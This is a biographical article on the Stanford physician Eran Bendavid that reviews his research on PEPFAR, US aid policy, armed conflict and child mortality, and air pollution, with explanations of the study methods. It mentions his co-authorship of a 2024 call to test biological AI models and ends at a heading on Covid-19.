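# Eran Bendavid: physician, global health researcher and co-author on AI and biosecurity

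## Medical training, first research and posts at Stanford

Eran Bendavid is an infectious diseases physician and a professor of medicine and of health policy at Stanford University. He studies how foreign aid, war, environmental hazards and epidemics affect people's health, mostly in poor countries. In an August 2024 article in *Science*, he and nine co-authors asked governments to test the most advanced biological AI models before release. Biological AI models are trained on, or can work meaningfully with, large amounts of biological data such as genetic sequences. Most of Bendavid's published work is statistical research on health and health care that is unrelated to AI, and it began about twenty years before the *Science* article.

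### Training

Bendavid earned a bachelor's degree in chemistry and philosophy at Dartmouth College, according to *Eran Bendavid*, a profile from Stanford's King Center on Global Development, which supports research on poverty. Stanford University's *Eran Bendavid*, a faculty page from April 2024, gives the dates of the medical training. Bendavid graduated from Harvard Medical School in 2001, trained in internal medicine at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania until 2004, and completed a residency in internal medicine at Stanford in 2005. The King Center mentions only the Stanford residency, but Stanford Health Care, the university's hospital system, lists both. Bendavid most likely began the residency in Philadelphia and finished it in California.

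The American Board of Internal Medicine certified Bendavid in infectious disease in 2008. In 2009 he completed a fellowship in infectious disease and a master's degree in health services research, both at Stanford. Health services research is the study of how health care is organised, paid for and delivered, and with what results. Most of his later papers use the methods of that field rather than clinical or laboratory methods.

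### First studies: withheld data and hospital weekends

Bendavid was publishing well before the fellowship. The earliest dated paper in the Stanford University profile, written with E. G. Campbell, is a 2003 survey of technology transfer officers, the university staff who license researchers' inventions to companies. It covered data withholding in genetics and the life sciences, the refusal to share data, materials or results with other scientists who ask for them.

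*Data withholding and the next generation of scientists* (2006), by Vogeli, Yucel and colleagues including Bendavid, reported a larger survey. In 2003 they questioned 1,077 second-year doctoral students and postdoctoral fellows in the life sciences at 50 American universities, with a comparison group from computer science and chemical engineering. Some 23% had been refused information, data, materials or programming behind published research, and about 21% had been refused them for unpublished research. Only 7.9% said they had refused a request about their own published work. Trainees probably receive few requests, and one established scientist can refuse many people, so the gap need not mean that anyone was lying.

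About half of the trainees (50.8%) said that withholding had slowed or otherwise harmed their research, and a third said that it had harmed their education. Trainees who had been refused were significantly more likely to report such harm. The refusals may have caused it, but people who have been turned away may also be readier to blame withholding for their troubles. Because the survey was taken at a single point in time, it cannot separate these explanations, and it is better evidence of how common refusals were than of how much harm they did.

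Bendavid's other early research was on safety in American hospitals. In 2004 he and J. S. Weissman published a short piece called "Should US hospitals go 24/7?" Three years later, *Complication rates on weekends and weekdays in US hospitals* (Bendavid, Kaganova and colleagues, 2007) addressed the question with data from 4,967,114 admissions to acute care hospitals in three states. The team used the Patient Safety Indicators, a standard set of measures that identify likely complications from hospital records. Most complications are hard to date. An infection that shows on Monday, for example, may have begun on Saturday. The team therefore used only eight indicators, for complications that can be tied to a single day, such as bleeding after an operation, an accidental cut during a procedure or an injury during birth.

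Four of the eight complications were more frequent at weekends, after adjustment for patients' demographics, the type of admission and the route by which they came in. Three of the differences were small. The odds were 7% higher for bleeding after surgery, 6% higher for injury to the newborn and 3% higher for injury to the mother in a vaginal birth without instruments. The odds of injury to the mother during a caesarean section were 36% higher. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 29% to 44%. Among patients who had vascular procedures, the odds of surgical complications were 46% higher at weekends. Complications of anaesthesia were less frequent at weekends.

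With nearly five million admissions, even a 3% difference is statistically significant, so the small effects are little guide to whether a patient should worry. The caesarean result is harder to dismiss, but weekend caesareans are more often emergencies than weekday ones, and adjustment can only remove differences that the hospital recorded. Weekend staffing, sicker patients or both may have caused the excess.

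In a companion study from the same year, Weissman, Rothschild and colleagues (2007), again with Bendavid, looked at hospital crowding. They took a random sample of 24,676 adults discharged from four hospitals and reviewed 6,841 of their cases for harm caused by care. At one urban teaching hospital, which ran above full occupancy for much of the year, harm was more likely when admissions rose and when each nurse had more patients. Results at the other three hospitals varied and were mostly not significant.

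### Posts at Stanford

After the fellowship, Bendavid stayed at Stanford as an assistant professor in the medical school's division of general internal medicine. A biography from that period describes him as a "disease modeler" interested in how governments decide on foreign aid for health and how that aid affects the people it is meant to serve. It appears on the website of DCP3, the third edition of *Disease Control Priorities*, a reference work on which health measures do the most for poor countries on a limited budget. In 2015 Bendavid also became a faculty fellow of Stanford's Center for Innovation in Global Health.

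Stanford University's *Report of the President* lists Bendavid's promotion to associate professor of medicine "without limit of time", Stanford's wording for tenure, from 1 December 2017. The university's *Academic Council Professoriate appointments* (2024) lists a second post, as associate professor of health policy, from 1 December 2023 to 30 November 2028. Bendavid was by then already a senior fellow at two of Stanford's research institutes. The Woods Institute for the Environment brings together researchers from different departments to work on environmental problems, and the Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies does the same for international affairs. The Freeman Spogli fellowship is "by courtesy", a secondary tie for someone whose main post is elsewhere.

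SciLifeLab's *Bendavid E*, a register of Covid-19 publications, lists Bendavid's affiliation as the Center for Health Policy and the Center for Primary Care and Outcomes Research. The first centre developed within Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute and the second within its medical school, and they have worked as one group called Stanford Health Policy. Its members include physicians and economists, which helps to explain why so many of Bendavid's papers use methods from economics.

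Stanford still listed Bendavid as an associate professor in April 2024. By May 2026 the King Center listed him as a full professor, so he was probably promoted between those dates, though university web pages are often out of date. In November 2026 the Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies' page *Eran Bendavid* listed him as professor of medicine, professor of health policy, senior fellow at the Woods Institute and senior fellow by courtesy at Freeman Spogli. These are the same posts he held in 2023, but at a higher rank. There is no sign that he moved to another employer, or to a post concerned with AI, in 2025 or 2026.

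One profile conflicts with all this, and it is the one a reader interested in AI is most likely to find. The page *Eran Bendavid* on the website of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) lists him as an assistant professor in a "Department of History of Medicine". The rank is years out of date, and Bendavid's own units place him in medicine and health policy. The page describes studying aid, malaria, HIV and food supply with "experimental, econometric, qualitative, modeling, and demographic tools", but doesn't mention any work on AI.

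### How the later studies work

Those tools matter because the questions Bendavid took up after 2008 rarely allow an experiment. Researchers cannot randomly assign war to one country and peace to another, for example, so they have to build a fair comparison from existing data or a model.

Cost-effectiveness analysis compares treatments or programmes by the health each one gains for the money spent. Its main measure is the ratio of the extra cost of one option over another to the extra health it brings. Health economists often measure health in disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs), where one DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. A treatment that averts many DALYs for little money has a low ratio.

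In a 2025 paper, Mlambo, Wang and colleagues, including Bendavid, asked whether heart valve surgery is cost-effective in Rwanda for people with severe rheumatic heart disease, damage to the valves that follows an untreated throat infection. They used a Markov model, which simulates patients moving between states of health with set probabilities, to compare each kind of surgery with medicines alone. They discounted future costs and health by 3% a year. In the model, surgery raised life expectancy from 7 years to between 11 and 13. Replacement with a mechanical valve averted 5.64 DALYs at a lifetime cost of $10,539. Its additional cost compared with medicines alone was $1,704 per DALY averted. Valves made from animal tissue cost slightly more and averted slightly fewer DALYs. Repairing the patient's own valve was the cheapest surgery but averted only 3.30 DALYs.

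Whether $1,704 is a good price depends on the threshold chosen. The team used three times Rwanda's economic output per person, or $2,307, which mechanical valves met. At one times output per person, about $769, no form of surgery in the study would have qualified. The ranking could also change, since repair would become the most efficient operation if repaired valves wore out at less than 3.7% a year.

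Researchers studying what has already happened must first find out who died, and many poor countries do not register all births and deaths. The Demographic and Health Surveys, standardised household surveys that record births, deaths and health in low- and middle-income countries, fill much of that gap. Interviewers ask women of childbearing age for the date of each birth and, if a child has died, the age at death, so a single survey gives a history of child mortality over many years. Because the questions are nearly the same everywhere, researchers can pool data from different countries.

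Bendavid did so alone in *Changes in Child Mortality Over Time Across the Wealth Gradient in Less-Developed Countries* (2014), using 85 surveys of about 1.27 million women in 54 countries. Bendavid split households in each country into a poorest, a middle and a least poor third to see whether poor children were catching up. In the 29 countries with more than one survey, deaths before the age of five fell each year by 4.36 per 1,000 births in the poorest third and by 2.06 in the least poor. The poorest third started with much higher mortality, so the ratio of the two groups' death rates is a stricter test. That ratio also fell, from 1.68 to 1.48, but it grew within 21 of the 85 surveys. The data are limited because mothers misremember dates and those who have died cannot be surveyed. The second problem matters a good deal where HIV killed parents and children together.

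Even good data on deaths do not show what a policy did, since deaths may have been falling anyway. Difference-in-differences deals with this by comparing the change over time where a policy applied with the change where it did not. Here is an invented example, in deaths per 1,000 people:

| | Before aid | After aid | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aided countries | 10 | 7 | −3 |
| Other countries | 10 | 9 | −1 |

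The estimated effect of the aid is 2 fewer deaths per 1,000, which is the drop of 3 in the aided countries minus the drop of 1 in the others. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute all 3 to the aid. The method also works when the groups start at different levels. If the aided countries had gone from 12 to 9, the estimate would still be 2, even though they would have ended level with the others and comparing only the final rates would suggest the aid had no effect.

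This holds only if both groups would have changed alike without the aid. If the aided countries had better governments and their deaths would have fallen by 2 per 1,000 anyway, then the aid prevented 1 death per 1,000, not 2, and the table would not show the error. Researchers usually check whether the two groups moved together in the years before the policy. If they did, the assumption is more believable but still unproven, because something else may have changed at the same time as the policy.

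When a policy benefits some people more than others, researchers can also check whether its effects follow the same pattern, which any rival explanation would have to account for. In 2018 Medicare, the American public insurance for older people and people with kidney failure, changed how it paid for calcimimetics, drugs that many dialysis patients need for overactive parathyroid glands. Until then, some patients had paid a large share of the price, while others had a full subsidy and therefore little to gain from the change. Caldwell, Cheng and colleagues (2025), including Bendavid, followed 509,765 patients through the change. The share who filled a prescription in a given quarter rose by 9.8 percentage points among those with drug coverage but no subsidy and by 2.2 points among those with a partial subsidy, both relative to fully subsidised patients.

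Aid programmes are hard to evaluate by comparing countries because donors choose where their money goes, and they may choose places where the need is greatest or where a programme looks likely to succeed. Bendavid faced this problem in 2009 in a first evaluation of the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR), the US HIV aid programme begun in 2003, which had not picked its main recipient countries at random.

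## HIV treatment and United States health aid: studies since 2008

### When to test and when to treat

A year before the PEPFAR evaluation, Bendavid published a paper on how doctors in southern Africa should decide when to start and change HIV treatment. Doctors in rich countries used two blood tests. A CD4 count measures the immune cells that HIV destroys, which shows how far the infection has gone. A viral load test measures the amount of virus in the blood, and can show that drugs have stopped working before the patient falls ill. Many African clinics could afford neither test, so doctors there often waited for symptoms.

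In *Cost-Effectiveness of HIV Monitoring Strategies in Resource-Limited Settings* (2008), Bendavid and colleagues used a computer model with clinical and cost data from southern Africa to compare three ways of monitoring HIV patients. When doctors relied on symptoms alone, simulated patients began treatment only after developing a severe opportunistic disease, an illness that takes hold when immunity fails. According to HealthDay, patients given CD4 tests began treatment when their count fell below a threshold or they developed such a disease, whichever came first. The counts also helped doctors decide when to change drugs. The most intensive strategy added viral load tests.

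Testing CD4 counts every six months and starting treatment at 200 cells per microlitre of blood added 6.5 months of life compared with waiting for symptoms. It also saved $464 per patient over a lifetime, though the saving depended on the price of hospital care. Starting earlier, at 350 cells, added another 5.3 months at $107 per year of life gained, for a combined gain of about 11.8 months, according to KFF Health News' *CD4 Tests Can Reduce Costs, Extend Lives of HIV-Positive People in Africa*. Viral load tests added only 2 months, at $5,414 per year of life gained.

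The team therefore favoured CD4 tests and early treatment. They left the case for viral load tests open because it depended on the price of the test and how often drugs failed. The World Health Organization now advises treatment for everyone with HIV, whatever their CD4 count, and recommends routine viral load tests. In *Cost‐effectiveness of routine viral load monitoring in low‐ and middle‐income countries* (2017), Barnabas, Revill and colleagues reviewed 18 studies and concluded that the tests were more likely to be cost-effective where programmes used cheap methods, acted on the results and let patients who were doing well visit the clinic less often.

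In *Cost-Effectiveness of Antiretroviral Regimens in the World Health Organization's Treatment Guidelines*, Bendavid and his colleagues also modelled five drug combinations for patients in South Africa, four that WHO recommended and the one most commonly used in the region. They followed simulated patients from their first appointment until death.

### The first PEPFAR evaluation

PEPFAR began as a five-year, $15 billion programme that concentrated on 15 "focus" countries, 12 of them in Africa. The five years were ending and its outcomes had not been evaluated when Bendavid, then still a fellow, began to study them. In *Study first to show AIDS relief effort saved 1 million lives*, an article from Stanford's medical school, he told Richter (2009) that an evaluation was crucial with so much money and so many lives at stake.

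He wrote the paper with Jay Bhattacharya, a Stanford physician and economist. It was apparently their first together, and they were still collaborating when the Covid-19 pandemic began. Bhattacharya became director of the US National Institutes of Health in 2025.

Bendavid and Bhattacharya's *The President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief in Africa* (*Annals of Internal Medicine*, 2009) compared PEPFAR's 12 African focus countries with 29 other African countries that had widespread HIV epidemics. It used data from 1997 to 2007, mainly from UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV. The two groups' trends did not differ significantly before 2003, but between 2004 and 2007 the annual change in HIV deaths was 10.5% lower in the focus countries. Bendavid and Bhattacharya estimated that PEPFAR had averted more than a million deaths, at roughly $2,450 in treatment spending per death averted.

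They found no effect on HIV prevalence, the share of adults living with the virus. Prevention lowers prevalence, but treatment raises it by keeping infected people alive, so a programme that succeeded at both might leave it unchanged. A post from the Center for Global Development, a Washington research institute, criticised prevalence as a target on similar grounds. The number of new infections would have been a better measure, but UNAIDS did not publish it. The flat trend did not reassure Bendavid, who told Richter that five people were becoming infected for every two who started treatment.

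The finding on deaths had a more serious problem. Most African countries did not register deaths, so UNAIDS had to estimate them. The Center for Global Development's *PEPFAR Might Be Saving Millions of Lives* (2009) explained that UNAIDS projected deaths from the number of people on treatment and an assumption, based on smaller studies, about how much treatment prolonged life. Projected deaths would therefore fall wherever PEPFAR put more people on treatment, whether or not the patients were surviving. The post called it "tautological" to use those figures to show that treatment was working.

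This objection is strong because Bendavid and Bhattacharya's data could not test whether HIV drugs were working under PEPFAR. Their conclusion was still plausible, since doctors already had good evidence that the drugs prolong life. Bendavid replied to letters about the paper in *Evaluating Outcomes of the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief in Africa* (2010). The next study avoided the problem by using different data.

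### The second evaluation: deaths that families reported

Bendavid and Bhattacharya wrote *HIV Development Assistance and Adult Mortality in Africa* (*JAMA*, 2012) with the Stanford economist Grant Miller and with Charles Holmes, PEPFAR's chief medical officer. Their data came from the Demographic and Health Surveys, in which many women report how old their siblings are, whether they are alive and, if not, when they died. The team used these answers to follow 1,538,612 adults in 27 African countries, nine of them PEPFAR focus countries. Of these adults, 60,303 had died.

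The surveys do not reliably show whether HIV caused a death, so the team counted deaths from all causes. This count would also include any rise in deaths from other diseases if, as some critics feared, HIV programmes drew money and staff away from other care.

The table gives the yearly deaths per 1,000 adults aged 15 to 59, adjusted for age.

| | 2003 | 2008 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 focus countries | 8.3 | 4.1 | −4.2 |
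| 18 other countries | 8.5 | 6.9 | −1.6 |

Deaths halved in the focus countries, but PEPFAR can't be credited with the whole gap between them and the other countries. Few surveys were late enough to cover 2008. Based on interview dates in a later replication, the 2008 figures seem to depend on Kenya and Tanzania among the focus countries and on Lesotho and Madagascar among the others.

The team's main estimate is smaller and more reliable. It comes from a difference-in-differences model that compares each country with itself over time and uses all the years from 2004 to 2008. The odds of dying in the focus countries were 16% lower than they would otherwise have been (95% confidence interval, 1% to 28%). The data were therefore compatible with an effect close to zero or one much larger than 16%.

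The estimate of 740,000 lives saved is similarly uncertain. aidsmap's *PEPFAR funding linked to lower death rate from all causes in Africa*, a report of Bendavid's talk at a 2012 conference, gives it as 740,800 deaths averted, with an interval from 443,300 to 1,808,500. The researchers also used UNAIDS data to estimate that PEPFAR had averted 631,388 deaths from HIV. The difference of about 110,000 does not show that PEPFAR prevented deaths from other causes, because the interval is far too wide, and the researchers concluded in the paper that they could not separate any such effect from the fall in HIV deaths. Richter (2012), in *740,000 lives saved*, came close to making that inference, writing that the study "suggests" PEPFAR helped to prevent deaths from causes other than HIV. At the conference, Bendavid also warned that the evidence against unintended harm to other care was inconclusive.

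### Objections to the PEPFAR studies

PEPFAR did not choose its focus countries at random. Bendavid and Bhattacharya acknowledged in 2009 that this limited how far their results applied to other countries. It also casts doubt on the results themselves, because deaths in the chosen countries might have fallen without the program.

The 2012 study offers three partial answers. Death rates in the two groups were almost equal in 2003, just before the funding began. The model also adjusted for HIV prevalence, national income, development aid and government effectiveness. The most persuasive evidence comes from comparing districts within the same country. The odds of death were lower in districts where PEPFAR was more active than in those where it was less active, by 17% in Tanzania and 25% in Rwanda. Differences between national governments cannot explain these results, but PEPFAR may have opened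 clinics first in districts that already had better roads or hospitals.

According to *PEPFAR and adult mortality* (Hein, Bagenda and Luo, 2018), Shelton argued in a 2012 letter to *JAMA* that the estimate should have accounted for each country's population and HIV prevalence. The model did adjust for prevalence, but the objection about population is harder to dismiss, because the average focus country had more than three times as many people as the average comparison country. The surveys also miss households made up only of men, who may have died at different rates.

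Duber, Coates and colleagues (2010), in *Is there an association between PEPFAR funding and improvement in national health*, used WHO's national statistics for 2000 and 2006 and found no significant difference in overall mortality between focus countries and others. Hein, Bagenda and Luo (2020), in *The President’s Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief and adult mortality*, tried to explain why this finding conflicted with the 2012 result. They first reproduced the 2012 result from Bendavid's data, with only minor discrepancies. When they limited the same data to 2000–2006, the reduction in the odds of death shrank only from 16% to 13%, but it was no longer quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

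So the shorter period probably hid a real effect because it left fewer deaths to analyse. But Hein and colleagues used the surveys and countries that Bendavid's team had selected, so although they showed that the calculations were sound, the comparison may still have been unfair.

Later research with different data also suggests that PEPFAR reduced deaths. Gaumer, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the impact of the president’s emergency plan for AIDS relief*, studied 157 low- and middle-income countries, 90 of which received PEPFAR money. An earlier version of the analysis, KFF's *Assessing PEPFAR’s Impact*, estimated that mortality between 2004 and 2018 was 20% lower than it would have been without the programme. KFF, an American health policy research organisation, notes that unmeasured differences between countries could still affect the result. Together, the studies make it very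 likely that PEPFAR saved many lives, but the exact number is uncertain.

### Money for abstinence

Bendavid took a less favourable view of Congress's requirement, in force until 2008, that PEPFAR spend a third of its prevention money on promoting abstinence until marriage. PEPFAR continued to fund abstinence and faithfulness programmes after that, and had spent more than $1.4 billion on them by 2013.

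In *Abstinence Funding Was Not Associated With Reductions in HIV Risk Behavior* (*Health Affairs*, 2016), Lo, Lowe and Bendavid used surveys of nearly 500,000 people in 22 African countries from 1998 to 2013 to compare trends in countries that received abstinence funding with trends in countries that did not. The funding made no detectable difference to teenage pregnancy, or to the number of sexual partners in the past year and the age at first sex, which they measured separately for men and women.

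People often misreport their sexual behaviour, which could hide a small effect, but teenage pregnancy is harder to conceal and did not change either. National surveys could also miss a benefit to the minority who attended the programmes. But the aim was to slow the epidemic across whole countries, so a benefit limited to that minority would do little to justify spending on this scale.

A 2015 *New York Times* article on early results suggested that PEPFAR had turned down offers to evaluate these programmes. Bendavid corrected this in a letter to the newspaper, which is excerpted in KFF's *Learning From PEPFAR’s Investment In HIV Treatment*. He called the suggestion "speculation on my part" and said that it misrepresented PEPFAR's commitment to evidence. He also praised American spending on HIV treatment and asked for more effort to learn from it.

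### The Mexico City Policy

The Mexico City Policy denies US aid to foreign organisations that provide or promote abortion, even if they use other donors' money to do it. President Reagan introduced it in 1984. Since then Democratic presidents have repealed it and Republican presidents have restored it, usually within days of taking office.

These reversals are useful to researchers because their timing depends on American elections rather than conditions in African clinics. The policy also affects some countries more because their organisations rely heavily on US money for family planning. If the policy has an effect, outcomes in those countries should diverge from outcomes elsewhere when a president restores it and converge again after a repeal. Another cause could explain this pattern only if it appeared and disappeared at the same times and in the same places.

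In 2011, Bendavid, Avila and Miller published a first test of the policy's effects, covering its return under President George W. Bush in 2001. *The impacts of the global gag rule on global health*, a review that uses the critics' name for the policy, summarises the study. The team analysed surveys of 261,116 women in 20 African countries. After 2001, the odds of an induced abortion rose 2.55 times as much in countries with high exposure to the policy as in those with low exposure. Use of modern contraceptives fell in the high-exposure countries relative to the others.

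A rule meant to discourage abortion may therefore have increased it, probably because many of the organisations that refused its conditions and lost US money also supplied contraceptives. With fewer contraceptives, more women would have had unwanted pregnancies. But the study covered only one change of policy, and other events in those countries after 2001 could have produced the same pattern.

Brooks, Bendavid and Miller (2019) could test the policy's effect better in *USA aid policy and induced abortion in sub-Saharan Africa*, because President Obama had repealed it in 2009. They studied 743,691 women in 26 countries from 1995 to 2014, with the policy in force only for the middle eight years. During those years, women in the more exposed countries had 4.8 more abortions per 10,000 women each year than the comparison predicted, a rise of about 40%. Modern contraceptive use was 3.15 percentage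 points lower and pregnancies were 3.2 points higher. The pattern reversed after the repeal.

The 40% estimate is much smaller than the 2011 estimate and more plausible. The three outcomes are also consistent with one another, as they should be if lost access to contraception was the cause.

President Trump restored the policy in 2017 and extended it from family planning to almost all US health aid, including PEPFAR. In *The Mexico City Policy and PEPFAR*, Moss and Kates identified 470 foreign organisations that the wider rule could affect. These organisations had received $873 million directly from PEPFAR over the previous three years for which they had data. Brooks, Gunther and colleagues (2023), including Bendavid and Miller, studied this version of the policy in *US global health aid policy and family planning in sub-Saharan Africa*. They used surveys of health facilities as well as of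 women, so they could examine the supply of contraception directly. In countries more exposed to the policy, facilities offered fewer family planning services, including emergency contraception. Women there used less contraception and were more likely to have given birth recently.

The estimates in these studies could still be wrong for several reasons. A new president changes much more than this policy, and other shifts in American aid may affect the same countries at the same time. Women often do not report abortions, and many of the surveys do not separate abortions from miscarriages, so researchers have to infer which were which. If women became more willing to report abortions in some countries than in others, that would distort the estimates. There have also been only a few policy reversals to study, however many women the surveys include. The latest will be especially hard to study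 because Trump restored the policy in January 2025, just as his administration froze most foreign aid.

### Health aid and opinion of the United States

Governments also give aid to win goodwill. *Impact of Health Aid Investments on Public Opinion of the United States* (2019), by Jakubowski, Mai and colleagues with Bendavid as senior author, linked data on American aid to 45 low- and middle-income countries with Pew Research Center opinion surveys conducted there between 2002 and 2016. Each additional $100 million in health aid was associated with a rise of nearly 6 percentage points in the share of respondents with a "very favorable" view of the United States.

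Each extra $100 million in health aid probably would not raise goodwill by the same amount everywhere, since that sum is large for a small country and minor for a big one. The United States may also give more when relations are already improving. The study is better evidence that health aid and goodwill rise together than that either causes the other.

### The cuts since 2025

PEPFAR still exists but is much smaller. In 2025 the Trump administration froze foreign aid, cancelled most aid awards and dissolved the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which had run much of PEPFAR (KFF, *The Trump Administration’s Foreign Aid Review*, 2025). A waiver let some life-saving services continue. The Center for Global Development estimates that by August 2025 the administration had ended 86% of USAID's nearly 6,200 awards across all fields.

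Treatment has held up better than many people feared. Ratevosian, in *How to Read the Latest PEPFAR Data*, cites a State Department figure of 20.6 million people on treatment with US support at the end of the 2025 fiscal year, close to the number a year earlier. But Miolene (2026), in *Real PEPFAR figures show decline*, reports sharp drops in testing, prevention and new diagnoses. People who miss a diagnosis now will not appear in the treatment figures until later, if at all, so a steady total is a poor guide to the years ahead.

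Monitoring, the subject of Bendavid's 2008 model, also declined. According to the Center for Global Development, the number of patients with a recorded viral load fell from 16.8 million to 15.2 million, and the number whose results showed the virus under control fell from 16.0 million to 14.7 million. Among patients with results, the share with the virus under control rose slightly, from about 95% to 97%. Treatment had not worsened for these patients, but 1.6 million fewer people had a result that could reveal failing drugs. The Center expects the effect on deaths to be well below the roughly 200,000 a year it estimated in March 2025 from a simple calculation based on the funding cuts.

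The organisations that deliver the services describe more damage. The American AIDS research foundation amfAR surveyed PEPFAR's partners between November 2025 and April 2026 for its *PEPFAR Pulse Study* (2026). The HIV magazine POZ (2026) reports that 52% of partners had lost at least one award, and that another study found 14% fewer children on PEPFAR-supported treatment in 2025 than in 2024. The State Department disputes what this fall means, telling Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that fewer children now have HIV and that the figures for South Africa and India reflect gaps in the data.

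The United States is moving towards a smaller role in the longer term. The Center for Global Development reports that some House Republicans proposed a bill in September 2025 to "perpetuate the wind down of PEPFAR" through agreements with individual countries. The administration's strategy, from the same month, also relies on such agreements and implies large cuts. Brookings, another Washington research institute, argues that the new approach ties aid to American political aims rather than to each country's needs.

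Bendavid's research is directly relevant to the effects these cuts could have, but he does not appear to have commented publicly on the cuts or published an estimate of their effects.

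## Armed conflict, environmental hazards and Covid-19: studies since 2016

Bendavid's studies of aid mostly compared countries. Many Demographic and Health Surveys record the location of each group of households to within a few kilometres, so he and his colleagues could also study hazards that affect some districts but not others, including war.

### Child deaths near armed conflict

Bendavid was the senior author of *Armed conflict and child mortality in Africa* (2018), a *Lancet* study led by Zachary Wagner, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford. According to its introduction, the Global Burden of Disease study, a standard source on causes of death, had attributed to conflict less than 0.4% of deaths among African children under five since 1994. Bendavid told Duff-Brown (2018), in *African armed conflict kills more children indirectly than in actual fighting*, that this source counted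 only direct deaths. Its figure would exclude a child who died of measles because fighting had closed the clinic.

The team matched 15,441 violent events from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish register of where and when people die in conflicts, with 1.99 million births in 35 African countries. For each birth, they checked whether anyone had died in fighting within 50 km that year. They compared babies born near deadly fighting with babies born in the same region in years without conflict. Duff-Brown instead describes a comparison with babies born farther away. That would have been a much weaker test, because places that suffer wars are often poorer to begin with.

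About 67 of every 1,000 babies in the sample died before their first birthday. Conflict nearby in the year of birth added 5.2 deaths per 1,000 (95% confidence interval, 3.7 to 6.7), an increase of 7.7%. The increase was 3.0% where the fighting had killed one to four people and 26.7% where it had killed more than 1,000.

The team also found higher infant mortality up to 100 km from the fighting and for eight years afterwards. The total increase over those years was two to four times the increase in the year of the conflict.

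The team applied the added risk to births across the continent and attributed between 3.1 and 3.5 million infant deaths from 1995 to 2015 to conflict, more than three times the number of people killed in the fighting. For all children under five, the estimate was about 5 million deaths. These totals are less certain than the 7.7% figure. At 5.2 extra deaths per 1,000 births, 3.1 million deaths would require about 600 million births near fighting, which is most of the children born in Africa in those two decades. Much of the total therefore almost certainly comes from the lingering effects of conflict, which are harder to attribute to a war because much else can change in a district over eight years.

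### Women and orphans

The same group next studied mothers. In *Women and children living in areas of armed conflict in Africa*, Wagner, Heft-Neal and colleagues (2019) used the reports on siblings that Bendavid had used to study PEPFAR. They followed 1,629,352 women aged 15 to 49, of whom 103,011 had died.

Their model estimates each woman's chance of dying in a given year based on whether there was conflict within 50 km, with fixed adjustments for her neighbourhood and the calendar year. These account for permanent differences between places, such as distance from a hospital, and for changes that affected everyone at once. The estimated effect of conflict therefore comes from comparing years with and without fighting in the same place.

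Nearby conflict raised women's mortality by 112 deaths per 100,000 a year, or 21%. Conflicts with fewer than 36 deaths in the year measurably raised the risk for babies but not for women. The most violent tenth of conflicts, with more than 826 deaths, tripled women's risk.

That last result depends heavily on the Rwandan genocide of 1994. When the team left Rwanda out, the increase in the most violent tenth fell from 202% to 32%, and in the next tenth from 47% to 9%. The genocide was so much deadlier for civilians than most wars that it is a poor guide to their effects. Including it also weakens the team's estimate that conflict killed about 310,000 women in the study countries between 2000 and 2017, because they based that estimate on the risks at each level of violence, which they had calculated from data that included the genocide.

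The surveys also covered 2.35 million children under 15, of whom 8.7% had lost at least one parent. Exposure to conflict raised the probability of having lost a parent by 6% on average and by 42% at the highest level of violence.

All these studies miss refugees who haven't returned, because interviewers only reach people who stayed or came back. Wagner and colleagues tested the effect of this by adding simulated refugees to the data. Even if half the population had fled and died at half the rate of those who remained, women's mortality would still have risen by 4% to 5%. In a scenario they thought more realistic, with a fifth displaced and dying at somewhat higher rates, the increase was 24% to 28%. Another error probably makes the estimates too low. The surveys record where the respondent lives, not where her sister lived, and a sister who lived elsewhere may have been nowhere near the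 fighting.

### War, poverty and hunger

*The effects of armed conflict on the health of women and children* (Bendavid, Boerma and colleagues, 2021), a review in *The Lancet*, extended the infant analysis to 64 countries in Africa, Asia and the Americas. Nearby conflict raised infant mortality by 7.4% overall, with increases ranging from 3.2% in Asia to 9.4% in Africa. The team attributed more than 10 million deaths of children under five to conflict between 1995 and 2015, about 6% of all infant and child deaths in those years. The risk estimates may be too low because they exclude Syria, Yemen and South Sudan, which lacked usable data. The team also estimated that in 2017 more than 630 million women and children were displaced by conflict or living within 50 km of it.

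Countries with many wars also have many child deaths, but poverty contributes to both. Comparing each place with itself over time removes the effect of constant poverty, but not of a sudden shock. If a drought ruins a harvest, children may die of hunger and young men may join a rebellion in the same year, and the estimated effect of the rebellion would also include the deaths from hunger.

Another difficulty with hunger is that war also causes it. Armies burn crops and block roads, and deaths from the resulting hunger belong in the total. According to the review, all but one of the eight famines since 1990 that killed more than 50,000 people were associated with conflict, the exception being North Korea's. Survey data rarely show whether hunger or conflict caused the other in a particular district, and they don't show what the children died of. South Carolina Public Radio (2018) reported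 that Bendavid could not say how many had starved and how many had died of diarrhoea or measles.

Colombia's death records give a cause, so they provide some evidence of how war kills children. In *Excess Child Mortality Associated With Colombia’s Armed Conflict, 1998-2019*, a study by other researchers, child deaths from malaria were 5.5 times as frequent in municipalities during years of conflict, and deaths from diarrhoea and malnutrition were each about twice as frequent. Deaths from injury were no more frequent. This pattern would be expected if war kills children mainly through disease and hunger, though Colombia is richer than most of the African countries in Bendavid's data and its war was different.

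### Air pollution, cyclones and heat

The method needs only a map of the hazard and a date, so it also works for hazards other than war. In *Robust relationship between air quality and infant mortality in Africa* (*Nature*, 2018), Heft-Neal, Burney, Bendavid and Burke combined satellite estimates of fine particles in the air with data on nearly a million births in 30 countries. A rise of 10 micrograms per cubic metre was associated with a 9% rise in infant mortality (95% confidence interval, 4% to 14%). They estimated that particle pollution had caused 449,000 extra infant deaths in those countries in 2015. Richer households were no better protected than poor ones. Pollution comes from traffic, fires and industry, which also affect health in other ways, so this study too relies mainly on comparisons within places.

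Bendavid also co-authored *Global population profile of tropical cyclone exposure from 2002 to 2019* (*Nature*, 2023) with Jing, Heft-Neal and colleagues. They laid storm tracks over population maps and found that an average of 560 million people a year were exposed to cyclones. This figure does not measure how many of them fell ill or died. More recently, Bendavid has taken the same approach to extreme heat.

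### The first Covid-19 article

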